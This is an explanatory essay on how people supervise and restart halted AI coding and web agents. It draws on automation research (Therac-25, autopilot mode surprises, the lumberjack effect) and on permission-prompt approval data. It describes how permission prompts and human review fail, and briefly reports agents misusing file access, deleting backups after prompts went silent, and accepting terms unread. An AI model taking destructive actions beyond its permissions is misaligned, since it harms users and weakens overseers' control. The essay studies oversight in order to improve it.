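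Students' SAGAT answers showed that they understood the state of the task better when the computer helped select the option or selected it alone, probably because they had less to do. Four of the ten levels show how the two results differ.

| Level | Who generates options | Who selects | Who carries it out | Recovery after a failure | Understanding of the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action Support | Student | Student | Both | Better | Lower |
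| Batch Processing | Student | Student | Computer | Among the worst | Lower |
| Automated Decision Making | Both | Computer | Computer | Among the worst | Higher |
| Full Automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Not among the worst | Higher |

Under Automated Decision Making, students understood the task relatively well but still recovered slowly, so low awareness cannot fully explain slow recovery. People may know in general what is going on but not be paying attention when the failure happens.

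A user who gives an agent a list of six tasks, or who starts one agent and then writes instructions for the next, is also working ahead of the machine. When the first agent halts, that user is probably thinking about a later task. The comparison is only suggestive, because eliminating boxes for a minute is very different from supervising software agents for an afternoon. But it gives a reason to expect that even busy, competent users will lose track of an agent's work.

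### Taking back the wheel

Cars offer a more realistic test of recovery, because drivers of partly automated cars regularly have to take over. In a set of experiments, researchers distinguished between when the driver physically took over, when their visual attention returned and when the car was stable. They found that drivers took 15 to 25 seconds after the physical takeover to return to normal driving. At 65 mph, a car travels between a quarter and almost half a mile in that time.

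Overload before the takeover is unlikely to explain the delay. Across 32 studies of automated driving, drivers rated their workload on a scale from 0 to 100%. The average was 43.5% for manual driving, 38.6% with adaptive cruise control, which regulates only speed and distance, and 22.7% with automation that also steered. Drivers in the last group had attention to spare, but they could turn it to something other than the road.

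Drivers who take over from an automated car have their hands on the wheel before they are driving normally again. Response times can be misleading in the same way when measuring how well people supervise agents. Clicking "approve" takes a second, and a fast click shows only that the person is back at the screen. A company that rewards reviewers for clearing halts quickly is therefore measuring how soon they return, which doesn't show whether they are ready to supervise the agent.

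### Does more automation make recovery worse?

If more automation reliably made people lose track of a system, the most autonomous agents would be the hardest to restart safely. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) defend a version of this claim in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, where "DOA" stands for degree of automation. They call it the lumberjack effect, after the saying about trees that the higher they are, the harder they fall. More automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works, but worsens performance when it fails.

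The main evidence is a meta-analysis that members of the group published in 2014, which statistically combined the results of 18 earlier experiments. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and calculated how closely this ranking matched the ranking of the results, on a scale from −1 to 1. This correlation averaged 0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance after a failure and −0.29 for situation awareness. More automation therefore tended to come with worse recovery, but the tendency was moderate and several experiments did not show it. In the experiment with the colored boxes, the correlation with recovery was almost zero (0.025) because the slowest recoveries occurred at two widely separated levels of automation.

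The harm seemed most likely when automation moved from analyzing information to selecting actions. Programming agents go further, since they also carry out the actions they select.

Most of these experiments used simple tasks. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2019) tested the claim with expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The operators ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerized procedure system, and during the tests a valve would fail to close. More automation did not make the operators worse at dealing with the failure, and their measured situation awareness improved. The researchers concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

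Wickens and colleagues raise several objections. The most important is that the failure was a stuck valve in the plant, while the automation, the procedure system, kept working throughout. A system that helps people manage faults could well help them manage a stuck valve, but this doesn't show what happens when the system itself breaks down or recommends a wrong step. The awareness measure is also open to doubt. It tested whether operators knew which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open.

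Wickens and colleagues add that with eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference. It also had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after the failure. The operators' ratings of their own out-of-the-loop problems did follow the pattern that the lumberjack model predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because measured performance did not match them. That was reasonable, since people are poor judges of their own awareness, but the result is still less one-sided than their conclusion suggests.

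The objection about the valve seems correct, and it distinguishes two situations that reviewers of agents also face. An agent may halt because something around it broke, such as a server that no longer responds. A capable agent can then help the reviewer, because it has already collected the error messages and tried the obvious repairs. Or the agent itself may have gone wrong, perhaps by mistaking one database for another. Its account is then unreliable, and this case is closer to the experiments in the meta-analysis.

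Jamieson and Skraaning nevertheless have a point about laboratory tasks, because a student in a half-hour experiment lacks an expert's prior knowledge of the plant. They draw on twenty years of realistic simulator studies and prefer to build knowledge from prototypes and experiments in complex work rather than rely mainly on general models. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues also studied a complex control environment, and their results favored automation. Workload fell as the level of automation rose, during both normal operation and disruptions, and people's performance varied least at the highest level. A middle level brought much of the benefit.

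On this evidence, a blanket rule that users should closely control agents to stay aware would go too far. There is most reason to worry when the automation selects and carries out actions, when the automation is what fails, and when the supervisor doesn't know the system well. All three conditions apply to many people who use agents, because they use them for work they could not easily do themselves.

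### Is "lost situation awareness" an explanation?

Endsley reports that, in a review of airline accidents from 1989 to 1992, problems with situation awareness were a major cause of 88% of those involving human error. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, who both study accidents, have objected to using the term this way because they think it labels what happened without explaining it. An investigator sees that a crew flew into a mountain, concludes that the crew had lost awareness of the mountain, and then gives that loss of awareness as the reason for the crash, even though the crash is the only evidence for it.

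Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied that situation awareness is distinct from performance, that researchers can measure it separately, and that claims about it can turn out to be false. SAGAT supports them, because the experimenter collects the answers independently of how well the person performs. According to the National Academies, a review by Endsley found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. The Academies don't say how many studies looked for such a link and found none, so the count doesn't show how reliably situation awareness predicts performance.

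The colored boxes provide some evidence for each side. Good understanding and slow recovery occurred together, which could not happen if "awareness" were only another name for performing well. But it also means an investigator cannot infer low awareness from a slow recovery.

The critics are right about accident reports, and the reply is right about experiments. An incident report about an agent should therefore never stop at "the reviewer lost situation awareness" but should name the fact the reviewer was missing. In the database example, a reviewer who approved the deletion might not have known that 1,200 records were missing, or that the user had asked to keep the table. A row count on the prompt would fix only the first problem.

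### A halted agent waits, but its history is long

A driver has seconds to understand the situation, while an agent that halts on Friday night may still be waiting on Monday morning. That removes much of the danger researchers have measured in cars and aircraft, which keep moving while the operator tries to catch up. Some time pressure remains if a prompt expires or a half-finished change has left a service broken, and reviewers may feel hurried because they want the work done. But in most cases they can take ten minutes, which is enough for a lot of checking.

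The reviewer of a halted agent has more to reconstruct than a driver taking back control of a self-driving car. A driver who looks up from a phone can see most of what matters through the windshield, and what the car did an hour ago hardly matters. With an agent, a wrong assumption in the third step can make the ninetieth step dangerous. Operators who ran industrial plants by hand also depended on history. They kept in mind their own predictions and decisions about the process more than the raw readings, and this picture took time to build up. The reviewer of an agent has made no such predictions or decisions, and has to recover the agent's from the trace. Returning to one's own work after an interruption is easier, because the person understood the work before stopping.

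Vigilance, the oldest concern about human supervisors, matters less when nobody was expected to watch the system. The National Academies call this arrangement "on-the-loop", meaning that people are not expected to step in before an error occurs but can switch the automation off or change how it behaves. A reviewer in this position opens the session with no awareness of what the agent has done. Their understanding then depends on what they look for and what they can find on the display.

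The National Academies also point out that a person overseeing an AI system needs to know what information the system has. For example, a reviewer who has heard about Sunday's address corrections may wrongly assume that the agent has that information too. The same problem can occur in a team of people when someone has information but the person who needs it doesn't.

### People overseeing a web agent

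In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues tested how well people supervise Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites on a person's behalf. They built 16 websites resembling well-known shops, social networks and video services. Each contained one dark pattern, a design that manipulates users into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for consent to data sharing. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight. When supervising, they watched a recording of Operator at work beside a text panel showing its plan. They could pause the recording, but letting it continue counted as approval and skipping ahead counted as disagreement.

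Supervised runs avoided the dark pattern more often than people working alone in ten tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. Tang and colleagues report improvements in 14 tasks, but that count includes the four ties. Avoidance rose most for the pre-ticked boxes, from 33% to 80%, but fell from 40% to 25% when a site misled people into thinking they had to create an account. Only about eleven people did each task in each condition, so one person changes a result by roughly nine percentage points, and the smaller differences mean little.

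Much of this success came from Operator. When the researchers tested it without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns and stopped to ask the user in the other five. If the recordings were similar, a supervisor could succeed in those 11 tasks by doing nothing, and the average avoidance rate there was 98%. In the other five, Operator would have halted and left the decision to the human. Supervised runs of those five tasks avoided the dark pattern only 54% of the time on average. People working alone managed 33%, so the tasks were hard for anyone, and supervision did help.

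The participants' accounts suggest why. Most accepted what Operator did until something looked odd, such as when it agreed to terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Many then ended the task, often without identifying the manipulation. Waiting for something to look odd is a sensible way to decide when to stop an agent, but it doesn't help a reviewer decide whether to resume one, which requires knowing what was wrong.

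Supervisors also looked mainly at the part of the page Operator was working on. Their answers showed that they had not noticed a dark pattern 66% of the time after supervised tasks, compared with 59% after tasks they did alone. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Another accepted Operator's choice of trash bags and realized only on returning to the page that the bags might be too small. Thirteen of the 22 participants had to guess why Operator made its choices, since the display showed its actions but not its reasons. Eight described switching back and forth between the recording and the plan.

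The participants used fictional personal details and had no money at stake, which may have made them more careless than they would be at home. But they watched each run from the beginning, while the reviewer of a halted agent often sees only the end. Reading the trace does not fully make up for missing the start. If the trace contains only the pages the agent opened and the items it chose, the reviewer will miss the options it passed over, as Operator's supervisors did.

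## Automation surprise: when a system does what its operator did not expect

An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect. It can happen even to operators who watch the system closely. Researchers have studied these surprises mostly in airliners, because a modern autopilot has many settings, called modes, and often switches between them by itself.

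Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, describes an example from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators. One crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain entered that altitude, which armed a capture function that would level the aircraft off. Shortly after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot entered a mode for leveling off smoothly and disarmed the capture function, which was no longer needed. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to climb faster. Earlier in the climb, this would have changed only the rate of climb. Now it also took the autopilot out of the leveling mode, so nothing was set to stop the climb. The aircraft passed 5,000 feet while rising at about 4,000 feet a minute. The captain remarked, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft leveled off at about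 5,500 feet, where it could have met other traffic.

The captain's explanation was also wrong. The capture function had armed, and the autopilot had disarmed it just before the captain touched the wheel. The only sign of this was a small display window that had changed from "ALT" to blank.

### Surprises, malfunctions and mode errors

No part of this autopilot broke. A malfunction is a departure from a machine's design, but an automation surprise can happen while the machine follows its design exactly, because its operator expected something else. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, list designers' responses to such cases, including that the system "performed as designed". That may be true, but it doesn't help the pilot predict what the system will do next time. A malfunction can also cause a surprise, for example when a sensor fails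 and nobody notices. But a reviewer who looks only for faults will find nothing wrong if an agent deleted files under a permission that the reviewer gave without realizing it.

A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the machine's current mode. The captain made one by turning the wheel as if the aircraft were still in an ordinary climb. A developer makes one by typing a command meant for a test server into a window connected to the live one. Mode errors often lead to surprises, but surprises can also happen when the operator has done nothing. For example, an autopilot holding a rate of climb too steep to keep a safe speed may change modes to protect the aircraft, which can sharply change the rate of climb.

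The out-of-the-loop problem concerns the person's state. The captain in the simulator was paying attention and giving the autopilot instructions, but was still surprised by what it did. A reviewer who has slept through an agent's run is out of the loop, but may have no expectations for the agent to violate. More frequent checks may help that reviewer, but they would have done little for the captain, who needed to know how two functions interacted.

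### What pilots knew about their autopilots

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied airline pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300. Its flight management system can steer the aircraft along a programmed route, including climbs and descents. They surveyed pilots, observed training sessions and ran a simulator experiment.

The survey went to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. About two-thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes or features they didn't understand. Of the 19 pilots who had experience with similar cockpits before the 737-300, 42% reported surprises, compared with 72% of those who had none. These figures probably overstate how common surprises were, because only 15% of the pilots replied and those who had been surprised may have been more likely to do so.

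In one account, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew did not change the cruise altitude in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. After the pilots started the descent, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path. The computer was following an outdated instruction that the crew had entered.

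The most frequently reported problem, with 54 reports, was that the computer rejected data. The airline used three slightly different versions of the computer's software, and a format that worked in one could fail in another. AI agents also change while people are using them, as OpenAI's Auto-review did in 2026, so a reviewer's knowledge of the rules may be out of date.

In the experiment, 20 pilots each flew a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service for an average of about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training on it. The researchers built the flight around problems that the survey and the training sessions had revealed. An instructor gave the pilots tasks and asked them questions during quiet periods.

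Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route. But more than 14 did poorly on each of seven other tasks, including abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which controls engine power, pushes the throttles forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen pilots left out that step when they described what they would do. Another task was to leave the automatic approach mode late in a descent, which a pilot might have to do quickly to avoid another aircraft. Only three pilots knew all three ways of doing this, and seven knew none.

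The researchers also simulated the loss of the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The signal's indicators disappeared from the display, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at it. As with the blank window in the MD-88, the only warning was that something was missing. An agent's prompts have the same weakness, because when software stops prompting the operator about a class of action, the sign of the change is a missing prompt.

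These failure rates show that pilots can fly an aircraft for years without discovering what they don't know about it. One participant said afterward, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots could manage with a few familiar methods, so ordinary flights seldom exposed the gaps. Some could recite a rule about the automation but failed to apply it when they needed it, and training that covers only the facts would not fix this. The rates don't measure how often pilots get into trouble, because the experimenters chose situations where they expected trouble.

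### Why the surprise comes late

Pilots who described incidents to Woods and Sarter asked what the automation was doing, why it was doing it, what it would do next, and "How did I get into this mode?" The reviewer of a halted agent has the same questions to answer. Woods and Sarter also quote a joking definition from 1995 of a software agent as a program whose interface is so obscure that its user has to think of it as a quirky but powerful person.

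They concluded that surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide: the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users don't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do. AI agents meet the first condition by design, since a single instruction can start hundreds of actions, but designers can do more about the other two.

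Better feedback is hard to provide. AeroSafety World (2008) quotes Boeing researchers who found that pilots missed 30–40% of mode changes, even though the display draws a temporary green box around each new mode. According to Woods and Sarter, crews generally discover their mistake from the aircraft's behavior, for example when it flies through an altitude where it should have leveled off. By then they may have little time to recover. Similarly, a person reviewing an AI agent may not learn of a changed permission until the agent has deleted a file.

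### Routine surprises and the crash near Strasbourg

De Boer and Hurts surveyed a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots for *Automation surprise* to find out how common such surprises are in ordinary flying. Pilots experienced about three a year on average, and the consequences were rarely serious. Fewer than 10% of the cases reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state. If those cases were typical, a pilot would encounter such a state less than once in three years, but an airline with 1,000 pilots could still have up to 300 such encounters reported each year. The survey could count only the surprises that pilots noticed and remembered.

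The crash of an Air Inter A320 near Strasbourg, France, on January 20, 1992, may have begun with a mode error that nobody noticed. The crew planned to descend toward the airport at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 800 feet a minute. The aircraft instead descended at about 3,300 feet a minute and hit a mountain ridge, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. On the A320, a pilot used the same knob to set either an angle or a vertical speed, depending on the active mode. The display showed "-3.3" for the angle and "-33" for a descent of 3,300 feet a minute.

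The French commission of inquiry could not determine with certainty why the aircraft descended so fast. It considered it rather probable that the crew had confused the two modes or selected the wrong value. It judged a fault in the control unit, such as a defective button or a corrupted value, highly unlikely but did not rule it out. The commission also found that the crew's workload had peaked suddenly, because they had to correct their course, prepare for landing and start the descent at about the same time.

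If the crew did confuse the modes, the autopilot carried out its instruction correctly and the display showed the right number. The crew would have needed to check the mode as well as the number when they had little attention to spare. Airbus later changed the display to show vertical speed with four digits, which makes it much harder to mistake for an angle.

Investigators can describe an accident involving automation surprise as human error or as a result of too much automation. Woods and Sarter reject both descriptions and call it a breakdown in coordination between people and machines. *Models of Automation surprise*, a 2017 field study, compared a model of surprise based on how an individual ought to think with one based on how people make sense of a situation together with colleagues and equipment. The data fit the second model well, which supports changing the cockpit as well as training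 the pilot. But "a breakdown in coordination" can explain as little as "lost situation awareness" unless investigators identify the exact step at which the machine's behavior diverged from what the person expected.

### Testing an operator's model of a machine

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a way to find that step in the early 2000s. They draw one diagram of the machine's states and the events that move it from one state to another. A second, usually simpler, diagram shows what the operator believes about the machine. An analyst runs the two side by side through every possible sequence of events and looks for three kinds of mismatch.

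1. In an error state, the operator's model puts the machine in one state while it is really in another, and the difference matters for the task.
2. In a blocking state, the machine responds to an action that the operator's model doesn't include, so the operator doesn't know the action is available or what it would do.
3. In an augmenting state, the operator's model includes an action that the machine will not carry out.

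The operator's model can leave out a great deal and still be adequate, as long as no sequence of events leads to any of the three. A pilot doesn't need to know about the MD-88's special leveling mode if a model without it always predicts correctly. The difficulty was that such a model predicted correctly most of the time, but not always.

Degani and Heymann also showed how to compute the smallest adequate model. In simplified form, the analyst groups the machine's states by what the operator needs to tell apart, such as whether the aircraft will level off at the chosen altitude. The analyst then splits any group in which an action works in one state but not in another, or in which the same event leads from two states into different groups. When no group needs splitting, the remaining groups are the states of the smallest adequate model. In the full method, groups can overlap, so there may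 be several equally small models.

Rushby automated a similar comparison with a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach. His model of the MD-88 autopilot includes only its four climb and altitude modes and whether the capture function is armed. To represent the pilot's belief, he added an ideal capture function that stays armed until the aircraft reaches the chosen altitude, unless the pilot turns it off. The combined model has at most 16 states. The program checks whether the autopilot is set to level off exactly when the pilot believes it is. Three events are enough to break this match: the pilot arms the capture function, the aircraft nears the chosen altitude, and the pilot selects another climb mode.

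The model checker covers all the possible sequences, while a simulator experiment with test pilots can cover only a small fraction of them. However, the model checker needs a description of what the pilot believes, which nobody can observe directly. Rushby suggests deriving plausible beliefs from training materials and expert advice. The result shows that a surprise is possible, but not how many pilots hold that belief or how often the three events occur in that order. Rushby meant only to demonstrate the method, and he notes that he doesn't know whether his description of the autopilot matches the real one.

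### A "Resume" button that does two things

The same test works on an agent's permission prompt. Suppose the reviewer believes that the prompt's "Resume" button allows one deletion, but it also turns off the prompts for other deletions. In the reviewer's model, the agent is either working and will halt before its next deletion, or already halted at a prompt. The software has a third state, in which the agent is working and can delete without a prompt.

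| Step | Event | The reviewer's model | The software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent requests the deletion of a log folder | Halted at a prompt | Halted at a prompt |
| 2 | The reviewer presses "Resume" | Working, will ask before the next deletion | Working, will not ask about deletions |
| 3 | The agent edits a file | Working, will ask before the next deletion | Working, will not ask about deletions |
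| 4 | The agent requests the deletion of the backups | Halted at a prompt | Working, backups deleted |

At step 2, the software stops matching the reviewer's understanding of it, but the reviewer has no reason to notice, because the log folder disappears as expected and the agent carries on. Step 3 also looks the same as it would if the reviewer were right. The reviewer is surprised only at step 4, when it is too late to save the backups. In the MD-88, the captain noticed the mismatch within seconds. With an agent, steps 2 and 4 may be hours apart, and a different reviewer may be on duty by then.

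All three kinds of mismatch can occur in this small machine. Step 2 creates an error state. If the software has a command to start asking again, there is also a blocking state, because that command now works but the reviewer's model doesn't include it. Step 4 creates an augmenting state, because the reviewer's model includes refusing the deletion of the backups, but the software gives no prompt for doing so.

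The smallest adequate model depends on what else the software can do. Suppose it can stop asking about deletions either because the reviewer pressed "Resume" or because a settings file allows all deletions. The software then has four states: asking, halted, silent because of the button, and silent because of the file. The reviewer needs to know whether the agent has halted and whether the next deletion will halt it, so the two silent states start in the same group. If the command to start asking again works in both, they stay in the same group, and a model with three states is adequate.

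Suppose that restarting the program cancels permission given by the button but not permission given in the file. After a restart, the software asks again if the permission came from the button and stays silent if it came from the file. The analyst then has to split the group of silent states, and the smallest adequate model has four states. The reviewer now needs to know both that the software has stopped asking and why. A feature that looks convenient by itself can add to what the reviewer has to remember.

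Designers can remove the mismatch by limiting the button to one action and adding a second button for the lasting permission, or by relabeling the existing button "Delete this folder and stop asking about deletions". Claude Code takes the second approach when it offers "Yes, and switch to auto mode". But its prompt after repeated blocks resembles the misleading button, because approving one action there also resumes auto mode. A reviewer who doesn't know this would expect a prompt for the next command and might not get one.

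### What a reviewer can still predict

Permission settings suit this kind of analysis well. If software sorts actions into ten classes and can allow, refuse or ask about each class, there are 59,049 possible combinations. Rushby reports that engineers who check hardware and communication protocols routinely explore tens of millions of states. An agent's developers could therefore check every combination against what a new user would plausibly believe, and repeat the check with each release.

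Nobody can do the same for a language model's choices. A model's next command depends on the text in its context window. With a window of 200,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the number of possible texts has about a million digits. Even the same text can produce different commands, because the software that runs a model usually picks each word with some randomness. The user whose agent guessed which job to cancel may have understood every setting but was wrong about the agent's judgment, and a diagram of the settings would not have revealed that error.

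Still, designers can prove something useful about the software around a language model without predicting the model's choices. The description of the MD-88 autopilot leaves out some physical limits, so the simulated aircraft can do things that a real one can't, such as reach an altitude before getting close to it. If the checker finds that something bad can't happen in this looser version, it can't happen with the limits added either. Developers can treat a language model in the same way, as a source that may request any action at any time. If the checker then confirms that no deletion runs without a prompt unless someone has knowingly turned the prompts off, that result holds whatever the model writes.

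The guarantee covers only actions that the software classifies correctly. In the database example, the rule missed a deletion inside a script. When a second language model decides what to block, as in auto mode, that part of the permission system is itself too complex to check exhaustively. Limits that do not depend on recognizing a command are more reliable, such as removing a database account's right to delete.

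A reviewer who resumes an agent can therefore predict what it will be unable to do with more confidence than what it will choose to do. The fifth restart condition covers both the agent's next steps and its permissions. The reviewer can look up the permissions but can only forecast the next steps, even when the agent has displayed a plan. Before resuming the agent, it makes sense to consider the worst action its permissions allow, and to narrow them if that action would be unacceptable.

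Experienced pilots do something similar when they are short of time. In Sarter and Woods's simulator experiment, pilots had to join a particular course soon after takeoff. Five of the six trainees chose the most automated method, which required programming the computer. Thirteen of the 14 experienced pilots used a simpler mode that they could set directly on a panel, with less typing and less time looking away from the flight. For a descent at 29,000 feet, when they had time to program the computer, most of the experienced pilots chose the more automated method. A reviewer has a similar choice after an agent halts and the halt is hard to explain. Switching Claude Code to Manual mode, for example, lets the reviewer check the next few steps before deciding whether the agent should work alone again.

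## Restarting by habit

A reviewer can have all seven facts available and resume the agent without looking at any of them. The captain whose autopilot climbed past 5,000 feet misunderstood the machine while trying to control it. But many people who restart a halted machine don't try to understand it, because it has halted many times and restarting it has always worked.

Reflexive resumption means restarting a halted agent out of habit, without using the information that bears on the decision. The term describes how someone decides, so a reflexive restart can still be the right decision. The habit forms because restarting usually is right.

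### Habit, trust, bias and fatigue

Suppose a developer has read an agent's first hundred requests to run a project's tests, found them all harmless, and approves the next one at a glance. This trust is justified because the developer has evidence about this type of command and would still stop at a request to delete a folder. A developer approving out of habit would approve the deletion too. To tell the two apart, an observer has to change a fact that matters to the decision and see whether the decision changes.

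Automation bias is a tendency to favor a machine's advice over other evidence. In the database example, a reviewer with this bias would believe the agent's statement that the copy is complete, despite having seen the row counts. A reviewer who resumes by habit would press the same key even if the agent had written nothing about the copy, so more accurate advice would help only the first reviewer.

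Alarm fatigue sets in when people hear so many false alarms that they respond slowly or not at all. A nurse with alarm fatigue may ignore an alarm, but a halted agent does no work until someone responds, so a fatigued reviewer who wants the work finished has a reason to approve quickly. Alarm fatigue can therefore lead reviewers to resume an agent by reflex, as can a deadline or a well-practiced keystroke.

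### The accident at Tyler

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built it, and 11 were in use in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and government records.

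When the machine detected a problem, it could shut down in two ways. After a "treatment suspend", the operator had to reset the whole machine. After a "treatment pause", which indicated a less serious problem, the operator only had to press "P", for "proceed", and treatment continued with the same settings. According to *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the article, an operator could do this up to five times before the machine suspended treatment.

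On March 21, 1986, a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for his ninth treatment, 180 rads of electrons to his upper back. The operator left him in the shielded treatment room and typed the prescription at a terminal outside. She entered "x" for X-rays, as she did for most patients, then noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up and changed the "x" to "e". She pressed the return key several times to accept the other entries. The screen showed "beam ready", and she pressed "B" to turn the beam on.

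After a moment, the machine shut down and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a treatment pause. According to the display, it had delivered 6 of the 202 monitor units (the machine's measure of dose) that the operator had requested. She immediately pressed "P". The machine shut down again with the same message and low reading.

The patient had felt something like an electric shock, or hot coffee on his back, and had heard a buzzing sound. He knew from his earlier treatments that this wasn't normal, and he was getting up to find help when the operator pressed "P". This time he felt a shock in his arm. The operator could normally have seen and heard him, but that day the video display was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. She learned something was wrong when he pounded on the door.

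Later simulations suggested that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, about 90 to 140 times the prescribed dose. He died of complications five months after the accident. The first exposure may have been enough to kill him, since another patient at Tyler died after a single exposure that April.

Leveson and Turner explain that the display showed a low dose because the beam had overwhelmed the chambers that measured it. A software fault caused the overdose, and it appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly. Part of the machine then switched to electrons while other settings stayed on X-rays, which need a beam current about 100 times as strong. The operator's experience contributed because she typed fast enough to trigger the fault and was used to resuming treatment after a pause.

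### Why pressing "P" was reasonable

The operator later testified that it was "not out of the ordinary" for something to stop the machine. The machine often reported a low dose rate, and she would turn it back on. Most of the messages had nothing to do with patient safety. At another clinic, a radiation therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The center in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 over two years without a serious accident. The operator had also been told in training that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

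The information she had at the time also gave her reason to continue. The machine had classed the problem as minor, and the display showed that the patient had received only 3% of his dose. A sheet on the side of the machine described Malfunction 54 as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose was either too high or too low, but the center's documentation did not explain this. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, AECL had expected to use these messages only during its own development work.

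The operator acted out of habit, but she would have pressed the same key even if she had read every word on the screen. The display was wrong about what the machine had done, and she had no way to learn why it had halted. Her best reason to hesitate was that she could neither see nor hear the patient, but that had been true before the halt.

The second accident at Tyler supports this. On April 11, the same operator made the same quick correction for another patient, and Malfunction 54 appeared again. This time the intercom was working and she heard a loud noise. She rushed into the room, found the patient moaning and went straight to the hospital's physicist. The patient died three weeks later. The operator also had the first accident in mind, so the intercom may not fully explain why she responded differently.

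The hospital and AECL had also restarted the machine without knowing why it had malfunctioned. After the March accident, the physicist found the calibration correct, and staff treated other patients with the machine for the rest of the day, although nobody understood the message. AECL's engineers then spent a day on tests and could not reproduce the malfunction. One of them reportedly said the machine could not overdose a patient. The center put it back into service on April 7, convinced that it was working properly. The NRC's restart criteria would have required an independent review first.

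The limit of five restarts had already failed to protect a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985. The display read "no dose", so the operator pressed "P" after each of the first four pauses. At the fifth pause, the machine suspended treatment, and a technician found nothing wrong with it. AECL later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. That November, a Canadian regulator asked AECL to make the machine suspend treatment after every dose-rate malfunction, so that operators could no longer resume by pressing "P". Leveson and Turner report that AECL only reduced the number of retries from five to three. Neither limit would have prevented the single restart at Tyler in March.

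### What a 97% approval rate can show

People who use AI agents also restart them many times a day by pressing one key. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. The company believes the high approval rate suggests many users are clicking through prompts reflexively.

The figure for plans shows that these users are willing to say no, but not that they read plans more carefully than prompts. A plan contains many choices, and a user may reject the whole plan just to change one detail. A request to run the tests gives them much less to disagree with.

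An approval rate also depends on how many requests deserve refusal. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would refuse that one and approve the rest, for an approval rate of 99.9%. Claude Code users refuse more often than that. The table shows four hypothetical reviewers who each answer 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are dangerous.

| Reviewer | Dangerous prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Approval rate |
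|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Cautious, notices every danger | 100 | 2,900 | 97% |
| Particular about style, misses every danger | 0 | 3,000 | 97% |

The last two reviewers have the same approval rate, but one catches every dangerous command and the other catches none. A 97% approval rate would be alarming if dangerous prompts were common. If one prompt in ten were dangerous, reviewers who refused only 3% of all prompts would approve at least seven of every ten dangerous ones. Nobody has shown that dangerous prompts are anywhere near that common in ordinary programming.

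The 97% approval rate also leaves out actions that no longer trigger a prompt. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Someone working on a disposable copy of a project may have good reason to skip prompts. Others may have turned off prompts they were already approving by habit, and the approval rate doesn't show how many users fall into each group.

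### Planting a dangerous command

To measure how many dangerous requests reviewers catch, researchers need to know which requests are dangerous. Waiting for real cases would take too long. If one in 1,000 requests is dangerous, a reviewer who answers 50 a day sees a dangerous one about every 20 working days. Measuring that reviewer's catch rate to within ten percentage points takes roughly 100 dangerous requests, or eight years of work.

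Real cases can also go unnoticed. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. Among the cases of harm or demonstrated attack where they could tell what the user knew, 10% of users noticed only later and 8% never did. If nobody notices the damage, the approval that allowed it looks correct. A planted test case avoids both problems, because the experimenter decides when it appears and knows the right answer.

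Anthropic had a research vendor run such a test, in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text was different, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not that it was interested in how they answered prompts.

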